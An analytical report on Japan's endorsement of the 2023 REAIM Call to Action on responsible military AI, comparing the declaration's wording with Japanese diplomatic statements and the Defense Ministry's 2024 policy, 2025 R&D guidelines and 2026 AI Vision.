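# Japan's endorsement of the 2023 REAIM Call to Action on military AI

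## What the Call to Action asks of a state

The REAIM Call to Action is a short international text on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by armed forces. Japan and other governments agreed it in The Hague on 16 February 2023, the second and last day of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The text has 25 numbered paragraphs and no legal force. A government that endorses it publicly declares its support for the contents. Other governments, voters and journalists can remind the state of this political commitment, but states do not ratify the text and no court could hear a complaint.

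The Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence organised the summit, with South Korea as co-host. According to the Dutch government, some 2,000 delegates came from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. Until then diplomats had discussed military AI mainly in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. That group deals with lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), roughly weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. In June 2023 the Dutch ministers told their parliament that REAIM also covered data analysis, surveillance and decision support, meaning software that sorts information and proposes options to a commander (Government of the Netherlands, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, 2023). They added that REAIM was no substitute for the formal talks on autonomous weapons.

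### Who endorsed it

Accounts differ on how many states endorsed the Call to Action. *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (2023) records the Dutch foreign minister saying that "more than 60 countries" had already joined. Toby Sterling's Reuters report, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023), gave the same figure, and Courthouse News reported 60, with another 20 countries attending but not signing. But the list published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names. Just Security's later *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* and a later American Journal of International Law note, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), also give 57.

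The press figure probably comes from the minister's remarks that day, in which he used round numbers. The better figure is 57 because it comes from a list of names. Palestine is one of the 57, which may be why the Dutch page with the list uses the phrase "countries and territories". The "more than 50" in the ministers' letter to parliament is also consistent with the list.

The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action. Russia, which the organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine, is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that did not. Israel, India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse it. Austria, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons, did not endorse it either.

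### How firmly the wording binds

Paragraphs 1 to 16 of the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* set out what the endorsers jointly recognise. The call itself has its own heading and runs from paragraph 17 to 25. Nearly every sentence in both parts begins with "we", and the next verb indicates how much a state has taken on.

| Wording | Paragraphs | What an endorsing state takes on |
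|---|---|---|
| "will work to ensure", "are committed to" | 6, 17 | A promise about its own future conduct |
| "strive to", "promote", "support" | 11, 14, 21 | An effort of no stated size |
| "affirm", "stress", "reiterate" | 9, 10, 12, 14 | Agreement with a standard, without a promise to meet it |
| "recognise", "acknowledge", "realise", "see a need" | 1–5, 7, 8, 11, 13, 15–17 | A shared view of the facts or of what is desirable |
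| "invite", "encourage", "call on", "welcome" | 11, 16–20, 22–25 | A request to others, sometimes including itself |

States say what they themselves will do only in the top row, and in paragraph 17 they promise only to keep talking. Paragraph 6, on human responsibility, is therefore the firmest undertaking about a state's own armed forces. It appears among the recognitions, outside the part headed as a call. It is also only a promise of effort, since "will work to ensure" is weaker than "will ensure". Courthouse News quoted the sentence from "to ensure" onwards, which made the pledge sound stronger than it is.

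The endorsers "invite states" to write national frameworks, so each endorsing government is also inviting itself. If it then writes nothing, that is awkward but breaks no promise. Only two of the nine paragraphs in the call, 18 and 19, are addressed to states in particular. The others are addressed to researchers, to companies or to everyone.

The Dutch hosts described endorsement in modest terms. *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), the Government of the Netherlands' page listing the endorsers, says they "underline the need" to move responsible use of military AI up the political agenda and to promote initiatives that contribute to this. In their letter, the ministers went a little further, writing that the endorsers had committed themselves to a process that should lead to responsible use.

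### The paragraphs that allow a check

Seven paragraphs are concrete enough to set beside what a defence ministry actually does.

In paragraph 6, the Call to Action notes that AI can shape decisions, and its endorsers undertake to work to keep humans "responsible and accountable" for them. This covers programs that rank targets for an officer as well as weapons that fire by themselves. The paragraph does not specify how much the officer has to do. Someone who approves a machine's list of fifty targets in a few minutes is still formally accountable for every one. A state's rules minimally satisfy paragraph 6 if they name the person who is accountable for a decision made with AI.

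In paragraph 12, the endorsers reiterate the importance of safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". The last clause could mean that designers must make oversight workable for a tired operator with only seconds to act, or that less oversight is acceptable in those conditions. The rest of the text doesn't settle which is meant. Courthouse News took the clause as a caveat and set it beside a remark at the summit by the retired German general Jörg Vollmer, who insisted that the human always has to make the decision and then noted that "there are exceptions". In practice, the relevant details are where a human can stop or override a system and how much time they have to do so.

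The endorsers address testing in paragraph 8, where they say that states that adopt AI too slowly may find themselves at a military disadvantage, while states that adopt it too early, "without sufficient research, testing and assurance", may cause unintended harm. (Assurance here means evidence that a system will behave as its users need it to.) They see a need to exchange lessons on reducing risk, but they do not say that a state must test a system before buying it. A ministry can therefore cite paragraph 8 as easily to justify moving quickly as to justify caution. A fair check has to cover both whether the state tests a system before fielding it and how it weighs the risk of waiting.

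Paragraph 10 uses "should" to set a standard for handling data, though endorsing states only "affirm" it. Armed forces should collect, use, share, archive and delete data for AI systems in ways consistent with international law and with applicable national and regional rules. They should also have ways of protecting data and controlling its quality from the early design phase. This expressly includes training data, the examples from which a system learns. For a system that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs, that would mean asking before development starts where the photographs came from, who labelled them and which kinds of vehicle are missing.

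Paragraph 13 covers the people who operate the systems. They should understand a system's characteristics well enough to foresee the possible consequences of using it, including those that result from limitations such as biased data. The Call to Action says this requires research, education and training, and it includes "reliance on the AI systems" among the training subjects. An operator may know how a program works and still trust it too much, so general courses on AI meet only part of what the paragraph asks.

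In paragraph 14, the endorsers promote the exchange of good practices and lessons so that states can understand one another's national frameworks and policies. They want companies to share their practices and lessons too. A state can contribute by publishing its rules, briefing other governments or sending officers to workshops.

Paragraph 19 is the plainest of the seven. It invites states to develop "national frameworks, strategies and principles" on responsible military AI. Anyone can check whether such a document exists, and Japan's Defense Ministry issued one in July 2024. However, the paragraph gives no guidance on what the document should contain, and its existence proves little about the summit's influence, because the idea was in circulation well before the meeting in The Hague. The US Department of Defense had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and NATO had followed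 in 2021. The Dutch ministers themselves pointed to a defence AI strategy they already had.

### What the text leaves out

The Call to Action does not define military AI. The day before it was issued, Hoekstra (2023) said in *Speech Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the opening of the REAIM Summit* that governments had to settle what AI is and who is responsible for its actions before they could set common standards. The hosts passed the first question to a new Global Commission, whose tasks included clarifying how to define AI in the military domain. According to HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026), the commission has since delivered its guidance report, which the outcome text of the third REAIM summit cites. In the meantime, each endorsing state decides for itself whether a drone's autopilot or a program that forecasts demand for spare parts falls under the 2023 text.

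The Call to Action also does not ban any use of AI, and the word "weapon" does not appear in it. It refers to international law several times but does not name international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which binds the endorsing states anyway. Paragraph 19 sets no deadline. States do not have to report to anyone what they have done, and no body is responsible for reading such reports or acting on them. An outsider can therefore compare a state's conduct with the text, but could not say when the state had failed to meet it.

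### Too weak, or as strong as it could be

Critics made most of these points within days. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told Reuters that the text left states free to develop military AI "in any way they see fit" provided they could call it responsible. "Where is the enforcement mechanism?" she asked. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, called the Dutch text and a US document of the same day "vague and incoherent" on responsible use in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023). It also complained that both had appeared at the closing ceremony, too late for participants to engage with them. The Dutch ministers describe a year and a half of consultations among states from every region, and talks with industry, academics and civil society. Both accounts could be true, since the government could have consulted widely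 and still given participants no time with the final wording.

The Call to Action does not mention autonomous weapons, as the Australian group Safe Ground observed in Gizmodo's *Australian rights group calls the summit a ‘missed opportunity’*. Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch warned in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* that the Dutch and US initiatives could encourage investment in such weapons. They preferred the Belén Communiqué, which calls for urgent negotiation of a binding treaty. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states adopted it a week after the summit.

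The preamble lists "the risk of unintended escalation" among worldwide concerns, but none of the 25 paragraphs mentions it again. An endorsing state has therefore acknowledged the danger without undertaking anything specific about it. This partly supports the complaint by experts, reported by Reuters, that the text failed to address the risk of an AI system escalating a conflict.

Hoekstra replied that AI is unsuited to a classic arms treaty. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had deployed them, and the weapon's name already described the harm. AI, by contrast, was code, "neither good nor evil", said Hoekstra (2023) in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table*. In his closing speech he called the work risk management and the conference a starting point. This is a good argument against a ban on military AI as such, but it does not answer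 the critics' narrower demand for rules on weapons that choose their own targets. The Dutch government partly supported that demand by seeking a ban, in the UN talks, on autonomous weapons that no one could use lawfully.

The better defence is that powerful states might not have signed a binding text. Sterling reported that such states, including the United States, were reluctant to accept legal limits that might put them behind their rivals. The CCW talks also work by consensus, so one government can block a result. The Dutch ministers told parliament that effective international regulation would eventually depend on a broad global dialogue. They considered the goal of starting that dialogue achieved because more than 50 countries had joined, including the United States and China, which they called the two most important players in the field. The Just Security account of the summit similarly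 finds the text unspecific and prudent in its commitments but politically significant because it united so many states on the subject.

The Call to Action could have been more exact while remaining non-binding. The US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy was also non-binding, but its twelve guidelines included legal reviews of new systems and senior officials' oversight of high-consequence uses such as weapons. By late October 2023, however, the United States had announced no other state's endorsement of it. The Call to Action had 57 endorsements on its first day, though the long consultations must account for some of that difference.

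Later summits lend some support to the case for a modest text. At Seoul in September 2024, the hosts offered a "blueprint for action" that strongly emphasized human oversight. The Japan Times (2024) reported that 60 countries backed it and China refused. The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted only 40 endorsements of the outcome among the 85 states that attended. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) page of Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since listed 45 states, including Japan but neither the United States nor China. The 2023 text is the only one of the three that both the United States and China have endorsed.

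Stronger wording probably isn't the whole reason, since the United States accepted the Seoul blueprint but not its successor. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, link both powers' distance to the wider shift in global politics over the preceding year. Armies, meanwhile, kept using the technology. Before the Seoul summit, Stop Killer Robots' *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) pointed to reports that Israel had used software in Gaza to suggest human targets, and asked what the criteria for "responsible" use were. The 2023 text contains no criteria that would settle such a case.

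## Japan's endorsement and what it said

Japan is the twenty-third name on the alphabetical country list that the Government of the Netherlands attached to its announcement of 16 February 2023. That is the best evidence of the endorsement, because it comes from the hosts who collected the names. Outside accounts agree with it. Just Security picked out Japan and Germany as technologically leading states among the 57. So did Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, a commentary for RSIS, the Singapore school, which put Japan in a group with the United States, China, France and Germany. (The Geneva Centre for Security Policy names Japan too, but its page reprints the Just Security article, so it isn't a separate confirmation.)

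The list contains only names, so it does not show who agreed to the text on Japan's behalf, whether Japan had asked for changes, or why it wanted to join.

### Japan in The Hague

It is not clear who represented Japan at the summit, though the Japanese ministries' records of official visits might name a delegate. No text of a Japanese speech there has been found.

The summit's format explains some of this. About 25 panels were open to the public, but the governments met behind closed doors on the second day. According to Just Security, 80 states took part in that meeting, many represented by ministers. What a delegation said there became public only if somebody released it. The Philippines did so four days after the summit, when its Department of Foreign Affairs' *PH Calls for More Rules, Human Control at Military AI Summit* (2023) reported that Undersecretary Carlos Sorreta had called for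 stronger international rules and human control over AI.

The Philippines, however, is not on the list of 57, so a government could evidently argue publicly for tighter rules without endorsing the Call to Action. Japan endorsed it but, as far as anyone can tell, did not publicly argue for any position. The Dutch foreign minister did not single out Japan at the end of the summit either. Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, thanked two countries that had "already responded": the United States, for its work on norms, and South Korea, for offering to hold the next summit.

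Japan's reasons in February 2023 therefore have to be inferred from speeches its officials gave later and elsewhere. These are decent evidence of Japanese policy but weaker evidence of what Japan thought it was agreeing to in The Hague, because by then Japan was also considering other texts.

### The first speeches afterwards

Three Japanese officials later made statements: Ambassador Ogasawara on 25 May 2023, State Minister for Foreign Affairs Takei Shunsuke on 18 July, and Deputy Permanent Representative Umetsu on 3 August.

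In *Statement by State Minister for Foreign Affairs of Japan Mr. TAKEI Shunsuke*, delivered at a UN Security Council briefing on AI, Takei (2023) called for AI that is "human-centric" and "trustworthy". As an example of the first, he said the military use of AI should be "responsible, transparent and based on international law". He added that Japan would keep contributing to the talks on autonomous weapons under the CCW. The rest of the speech did not discuss armed forces. It covered terrorists' misuse of AI, the G7 process on generative AI that Japan had launched, and ways the UN could use AI, such as to monitor sanctions.

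Takei did not mention REAIM, although Japan had endorsed its text five months earlier. I wouldn't read much into this, because the speech was short and its subject was broad.

 

The word "transparent" is more significant because it does not appear in the Call to Action. Endorsers of the Call promote exchanges of good practice, but a ministry can do that while sharing only what it chooses. Transparency is a more demanding standard, and Japanese diplomats raised it again.

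### Umetsu's case for political commitments

Umetsu made the fullest Japanese argument for texts like the Call to Action at the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in Geneva where states negotiate arms control treaties. The argument had three parts.

Umetsu first said that industry has to be involved in making the rules. One reason, given in paragraph 17 of the Call to Action, is that AI is developed mainly in the civil sphere. A defence ministry that buys a program from a company may not know what data went into it or how it fails, and a rule that ignores this could be impossible to follow.

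Umetsu then argued that political commitments are usually the better first step and can later provide a basis for binding law. This approach is attractive because governments can agree on such a text without ratifying it, test it on systems that are changing quickly, and write into a treaty only what has worked. But the argument concerns which step should come first and gives no reason to stop at political commitments. The word "usually" also allows for cases in which states should go straight to a treaty.

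Finally, Umetsu wanted the parallel initiatives to be consistent with one another. Inconsistency was already a practical problem. As Just Security pointed out, neither the Call to Action nor the US Political Declaration refers to the other. The Call to Action uses the phrase "human oversight" and the Declaration uses "appropriate levels of human judgement", so a government that endorses both could follow whichever it finds less demanding.

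The part about industry is harder to apply than it sounds. Teeratanabodee objected that, despite the Dutch consultations, neither companies nor civil society groups took part in drafting the Call to Action, although people who build and test AI could have judged whether its proposals were feasible. Just Security observed that some firms at the summit worked openly on the ethical problems, as in Europe's Future Combat Air System, a fighter aircraft project with its own expert commission on responsible use, while others seemed to build and sell without much concern for ethics or transparency. These other firms have an obvious interest in loose rules, so it matters who is consulted and whether their requests are public.

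### The Political Declaration

Japan's next endorsement, of the US-led Political Declaration, was much better documented. On 13 November 2023 its ambassador to the UN, Ishikane Kimihiro, announced at an event for the declaration that Japan "fully endorses" it and would contribute to carrying it out (Ishikane 2023, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador ISHIKANE Kimihiro*). The Japan Times reported that Japan and 44 other countries had endorsed it. The Foreign Ministry, quoted by the newspaper, said Japan shared the US aim of reducing the "risks and uncertainties" of military AI and welcomed efforts to make its use comply better with international humanitarian law. Japan had followed the initiative since its launch in February.

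No comparable explanation of the REAIM endorsement is known. Ambassador Ishikane mentioned the summit, welcoming "recent discussions" there and at Britain's AI Safety Summit, and looking forward to the next one in South Korea. He did not mention the Call to Action or Japan's endorsement of it.

In the speech, Ishikane promised that Japan "will promote efforts to adopt and implement AI principles in the military domain". This goes further than paragraph 19 of the Call to Action, which only invites states to develop principles, though "promote efforts" could refer to other countries' efforts as well as Japan's own. Ishikane made the promise while praising the Political Declaration. When Japan's Defense Ministry issued its first AI policy eight months later, it was therefore acting in line with both texts, and Japan's diplomats had talked more about the Declaration than about the Call to Action.

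Ishikane also asked for things that the Call to Action lacks. One was the disclosure of "AI strategies, policies, and military applications", which the ambassador called an important way to build confidence between states. By that standard, Japan should not only publish a policy but also disclose something about what its forces use AI for. Another concerned nuclear weapons, where Ishikane welcomed the commitment by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control and encouraged the other nuclear powers to follow.

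The ambassador said that states should consider ways to identify, assess, prevent and, where feasible, reduce risk throughout a weapon system's life cycle. The ambassador added that people who use or oversee AI need education and training and that, as Umetsu had also said, developers should be closely involved.

Ishikane then said the Declaration's basic framework was "fully aligned" with the priorities Japan had just outlined. Diplomats often say this kind of thing, but if it was true, endorsing the document required little change in policy. It would then be wrong to attribute all of Japan's later caution to the Declaration, or to the similar but vaguer Call to Action. An endorsement can still give officials who already favour caution something to cite, and make it more awkward for a later government to drop the policy.

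### Seoul, New York and A Coruña

Japan also backed the "Blueprint for Action" from the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, though the evidence is slightly less direct than for The Hague. *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald report on Daum News, lists Japan among the endorsers, citing South Korea's Foreign Ministry. The ministry's own summary, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), gives the same total of 61 supporters but does not name them.

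The blueprint is closer than the 2023 text to what Japan had asked for. It names international humanitarian law, covers systems throughout their life cycle, and stresses human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. That last clause resembles Ishikane's request of the previous November, but there is no evidence that Japan got it included, and other governments wanted it too. China, presumably one of the states Ishikane had in mind, sent a delegation to Seoul but declined to support the document.

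Japan did not endorse REAIM by name at the UN until 4 April 2025, when its deputy permanent representative, Mikanagi Tomohiro, spoke at an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering organised by members of the Security Council. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador MIKANAGI Tomohiro*, Mikanagi (2025) expressed support for "relevant initiatives", including REAIM and the Political Declaration, and saw an "urgent need" for more international cooperation. Mikanagi added that Japan was working in the UN to make the various initiatives develop in a "synergistic and complementary manner". This had been Umetsu's third point twenty months earlier, when there were fewer initiatives to reconcile.

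The third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, was a better test of Japan's interest because the United States stayed out. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, opens with the view that responsible military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security". It mentions better protection of civilians as a possible benefit, as Ishikane had. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists Japan among the 45 endorsers.

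Of the 57 governments on the Dutch list of 2023, only 33, including Japan, are also on the Spanish one. The other 24 did not endorse the Spanish document, even though it has no legal force. They include the United States, China, Poland, the three Baltic states, Malaysia and Qatar. Japan endorsed the document at A Coruña although the United States, its main ally, had not, so loyalty to that ally doesn't explain the decision. Such loyalty could have explained Japan's enthusiasm in November 2023, when the United States had written the text and convened the meeting.

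### Do voluntary texts delay binding ones?

Umetsu's argument depends on a second step eventually following the first. Critics of voluntary texts fear it won't, because a government that has endorsed one can point to it whenever somebody asks for a law, and its forces meanwhile buy systems that it will later be unwilling to give up.

The origins of the Hague summit and the CCW's experience both lend this some support. According to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), the summit resulted from a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament asked the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. The summit produced a non-binding text that does not mention autonomous weapons. The CCW's expert group produced eleven non-binding principles on these weapons in 2019, but Just Security noted that by early 2023 it had not moved significantly closer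 to a ban.

But it is hard to show that the voluntary texts caused the delay. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single opponent could have blocked a treaty even without the 2019 principles, and the deadlock began before the Call to Action. Some governments have also pursued both a treaty and voluntary texts. Chile joined Brazil and Mexico in 2021 in proposing elements of a framework for autonomous weapons, and later endorsed the Call to Action. Austria wanted a ban but also endorsed the A Coruña text.

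In its speeches, Japan also kept the voluntary texts separate from the work on binding rules. Takei promised further work on rules in the CCW, Ishikane said that the Political Declaration "complements and reinforces" that work, and Mikanagi wanted the CCW's expert group to keep the central role in establishing rules for autonomous weapons. None of them presented the voluntary texts as a replacement. However, any CCW member can block binding rules, so referring the question there does not amount to pressing for a result.

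The objection is weakest for the other uses of military AI, such as software that sorts intelligence or proposes targets, because governments were not negotiating a treaty on these that a voluntary text could have delayed. For these uses, Umetsu's sequence was reasonable to try in 2023, but it is not yet clear whether it is working.

So far it has led to more political texts. In Seoul, Kenya's defence minister announced that Kenya would join the Netherlands and South Korea in leading the first UN resolution on responsible military AI, and the UN adopted a resolution that November. The Dutch government presented the resolution as a result of REAIM that "lays the foundation for international norms that countries must follow" (*United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution*, 2024). This is the path Umetsu had described, but such a resolution is itself a recommendation, and the binding norms have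 yet to be written.

Political texts sometimes become law. The UN General Assembly adopted the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the two treaties based on it followed 18 years later, in 1966. That would be a very long time in AI, and REAIM may not have the momentum to last that long. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) found it unclear whether there would be a fourth meeting. It also noted that the A Coruña text left out three of the five core recommendations made by the Global Commission, which the first summit had created.

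In March 2023 Teeratanabodee suggested that each government behind the Call to Action draw up a national plan, and that the next summit check their progress. This would have been as voluntary as the Call to Action itself, but it would have shown which states were making progress and given treaty negotiators some practice to build on. Japan had reason to support the idea, since its diplomats often asked for transparency. But Takei, Ishikane and Mikanagi did not propose this kind of reporting, and none of them said when, or under what conditions, Japan would consider the time right for binding rules on military AI beyond autonomous weapons.

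## Japan's defence AI rules compared with the text

When Japan endorsed the Call to Action, it was already planning to use AI in its armed forces but had no general policy on how. Two months earlier, on 16 December 2022, the cabinet had approved a National Security Strategy, a National Defense Strategy and a Defense Buildup Program. According to the Ministry of Defense's Basic Policy of July 2024 (*防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針*), the last two provided for AI in unmanned vehicles, in command and intelligence systems, and in research on software to help commanders decide.

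Japan's Ministry of Defense had been paying outside advisers on AI since fiscal 2020 and hiring civilian data analysts since fiscal 2021. The ministry's slide set *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025) dates a long-endurance underwater drone project to fiscal 2019 and an aerial drone AI project to fiscal 2022. So Japan had decided to use military AI before the Hague summit and wrote its general rules afterwards.

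### The 2024 Basic Policy

The Basic Policy was the first AI policy from Japan's Ministry of Defense, according to the ministry's one-page outline. The ministry's English documents call it the "MOD Artificial Intelligence Strategy". The two main reasons for it came from the National Defense Strategy. The first was that war was changing, and Japan's future defences would depend on whether the Self-Defense Forces (SDF) could adapt. The second was that Japan's population was shrinking and ageing, so the SDF had to do more with fewer people. The ministry also wanted the three services to share scarce data and specialists, and wanted companies and other governments to know what to expect.

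Unlike the Call to Action, the policy has a working definition of AI. The definition covers machine learning, in which a program finds rules in data, and excludes older software that follows rules people wrote. The ministry explains that learned systems bring their own problems, such as bias from unbalanced training data. Under this definition, a program that ranks targets by a fixed formula would fall outside the policy, although an officer could trust it just as blindly.

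The ministry chose seven areas for AI:

- detecting and identifying targets
- collecting and analysing intelligence
- command and control
- logistics
- unmanned vehicles
- cybersecurity
- office work

The list is not exhaustive, and the ministry encourages staff to try AI in other areas. "Command and control" includes more advanced targeting and proposing courses of action to a commander.

The policy says AI suits tasks where a person has identified the problem, a correct answer exists, the software can do that kind of work and there is enough good data. It also warns that AI's answers are limited in situations without precedent, and that accuracy drops when the data differ from the training data. A program trained on photographs of ships in harbour may do badly with the same ships in heavy seas. Such situations are common in war, so these warnings apply most to combat uses.

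The policy's central rule is that AI supports human judgment and that the ministry must ensure human involvement. The policy doesn't specify how much involvement is required or at what stage. It takes the rule from two civilian documents, the government's 2019 principles for human-centred AI and its April 2024 guidelines for businesses that develop or use AI. The 2019 principles are almost four years older than the Call to Action.

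The policy also takes most of its treatment of risk from the business guidelines. The Defense Ministry said that not all of the guidelines suited armed forces, then reproduced the points it considered important. These include preventing over-reliance on automated systems, keeping a human able to control them, and storing logs so that people can later check how a system reached its answer. These aims are sensible, but the 2024 policy contains no procedure for checking whether a project meets them.

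The ministry was more specific about data. It admitted that it had not been properly organised to use data and had only begun building the infrastructure for training AI in fiscal 2023. It planned to list the data it held, agree on common formats, set rules for access and protect the data against tampering. The head of its Bureau of Defense Buildup Planning would in effect serve as chief data officer.

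### The 2025 guidelines

Defence Minister Nakatani announced the missing procedure on 6 June 2025, in guidelines that cover only research and development. According to the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025), he said the guidelines were meant to manage risk across the ministry's research programmes and to give companies some predictability so that more of them would take part.

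Under Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025), officials first ask whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive capability in the system that contains it. If it doesn't, the project is low-risk, and the office running it assesses its own work against a list of technical questions. If it does, the project goes to a legal and policy review before it starts.

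That review has two requirements. The planned system must be usable in accordance with international humanitarian law and Japanese law, which means, among other things, that it can distinguish military targets from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. It also must not be a lethal autonomous weapon that operates entirely without human involvement. Failure ends the project. A project that passes becomes "high-risk" and moves on to a technical review, which covers:

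- the operator's role and responsibility
- the operator's understanding of the system, including measures against over-reliance
- bias in the data and the model
- records that allow later verification
- reliability, tested in several ways
- safety mechanisms in case of malfunction
- compliance with the law during operation

The technical review is repeated at several points, including before the project starts, before the ministry approves the design, before testing and before operational use. Repeating it makes sense because a promising design can turn into a bad prototype.

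The ministry makes these decisions in internal meetings. Legal experts and the responsible offices take part in the legal review, and staff with specialist knowledge of AI conduct the technical review. According to the ministry's slides, the technical reviewers may consult outside AI experts, but the slides give those experts no other role. The guidelines do not provide for publishing the results, and they leave the details of procedure and organisation to separate rules. They specify cancellation for a project that fails the legal review, but no equivalent consequence for one that fails the technical review.

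### A patrol drone goes through the procedure

Suppose the ministry wants a drone that recognises landing craft in video of the coast. In the simplest version, the drone sends labelled pictures to an analyst and the system contains no weapon. This version is low-risk, so the project office checks its own work.

If the same software also passed a vessel's position to a missile launcher in the same system, the AI's output would affect a destructive function, and the legal review would begin while the drone was still being planned. Reviewers would ask how the system distinguishes a landing craft from a ferry, and how the crew would avoid an attack likely to cause excessive civilian harm. They should reject the project if the launcher would fire by itself whenever the radio link failed, with no human judgment at any stage, but it could pass if an officer had to approve each launch.

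The technical reviewers would then check whether the officer had enough time and information to say no. They might find that the training pictures included very few fishing boats at dusk, which would be a reason to collect more before testing. After tests, and perhaps a trial with a unit, the ministry could hand over the system and the job of managing its risks.

A case between these two versions is harder to classify. Suppose the analyst reads the position off the screen and radios it to a separate missile battery. The AI has still influenced an attack, but the answer to the sorting question depends on whether the drone and the battery count as one system, which the guidelines do not settle. If they count as separate systems, software that recommends targets could go through with a self-assessment, although the Call to Action's paragraph on human responsibility applies to decisions of this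 kind.

The guidelines leave a bigger gap for finished products. They cover only research and development, mainly of prototypes, so they would not apply if the ministry bought the drone ready-made. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes procurement as one of the ways states carry out their policy commitments. A country that has no comparable review for the systems it buys leaves out much of that process. For projects already under way in June 2025, the ministry promised only to consider each case individually.

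### The Defense AI Vision

By the second half of 2026, Japan's Ministry of Defense was worried about falling behind. Its August budget request, *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026), put AI first among nine priorities. In September it published an analysis of the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, which concluded that the SDF must keep up with the speed of American decision-making, according to *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (Jiji Press, 2026). Defence Minister Koizumi Shinjiro then announced that the ministry would revise its two-year-old policy, telling reporters, "We will not hesitate to make a necessary revision" (Jiji Press, *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov*, 2026).

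The result, the Defense AI Vision, appeared on 27 November 2026. The fullest account is 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site. It lists five principles:

1. Humans hold judgment and responsibility.
2. Use is responsible and follows laws and rules.
3. Systems are safe, reliable, transparent and accountable.
4. The ministry secures its own continuing ability to use the technology and data it needs.
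5. Adoption starts from the mission, and is followed by rapid introduction and improvement.

The Kyodo News report *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the first principle as stronger than the old policy. The ministry used to require "human involvement" and now says that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility".

The ministry's approach is certainly clearer about who answers for the outcome, but it is less certain to mean more human control. The ministry wants to move away from people merely checking AI output. They would instead set a system's purpose and authority, supervise it according to its use and risk, and step in when necessary. This could give people real influence over decisions instead of a routine approval role, or it could mean that they look at outputs less often. A supervisor may see only the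 cases that the system flags, while a person who checks every output at least sees them all, even if they approve too quickly.

The ministry probably had practical reasons for the change. The Vision discusses AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks across several systems, and nobody can usefully approve each small step they take. Without that approval, supervision has to be good. The ministry has left the decision about which missions need supervision, and at what stage, to a later plan.

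Its measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, are more concrete. Users and supervisors are to receive training, and must compare an AI proposal with other information and their own expertise. In command and control, they should be able to see, as far as possible, the assumptions and information behind a proposal, how certain it is, and its limits. The officer with the patrol drone could then learn that the software had little data on boats in fog, though this wouldn't help much if the officer had only four seconds to decide.

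Under the Vision, the ministry is also to test a system before introducing it, monitor it in use, re-evaluate it regularly and check each update. If an update makes the system perform worse, staff should be able to roll it back to an earlier state. For example, if a new version of the drone's software mistook more ferries for landing craft, the unit could restore the old version while engineers looked for the cause, provided that someone had kept it and the contract allowed its use.

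Under the fourth principle, the ministry wants to decide for itself when to update, stop or replace a system, and to be able to take its data elsewhere when a contract ends. In *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか*, the journalist 小島 (2026) considers this quite a high bar, given how dominant American AI companies are. The same column describes the 2024 policy as somewhat restrained and the new one as a push for active use. That fits Kyodo's reading, since the ministry can tighten its wording on responsibility while using AI much more.

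So far the ministry has only outlined the organisation. Its chief digital officer will also become chief AI officer and chief data officer, and a body under that officer will manage data across the ministry. The Vision contains no budgets or deadlines, but an implementation plan is to give each priority project a schedule, measures of success and a person responsible.

### Which of these documents cite REAIM

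The defence ministry's 2024 Basic Policy refers to the Call to Action as the "REAIM declaration" in a section on arms control and ethics. It says more than 60 countries, including Japan, supported the declaration, though the Dutch list has 57 names. It also says that both this text and the US-led Political Declaration stress international humanitarian law, but the Call to Action never mentions that law. The ministry commits to using AI with due attention to these international discussions, and to checking that AI equipment is lawful before developing or introducing it. This is the best documentary evidence that the endorsement had some effect inside the ministry.

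But it is not strong evidence. In the section that promised the 2025 guidelines, the ministry named two commitments it wanted to put into practice: Japan's pledge on fully autonomous lethal weapons and the Political Declaration. It did not include REAIM among them.

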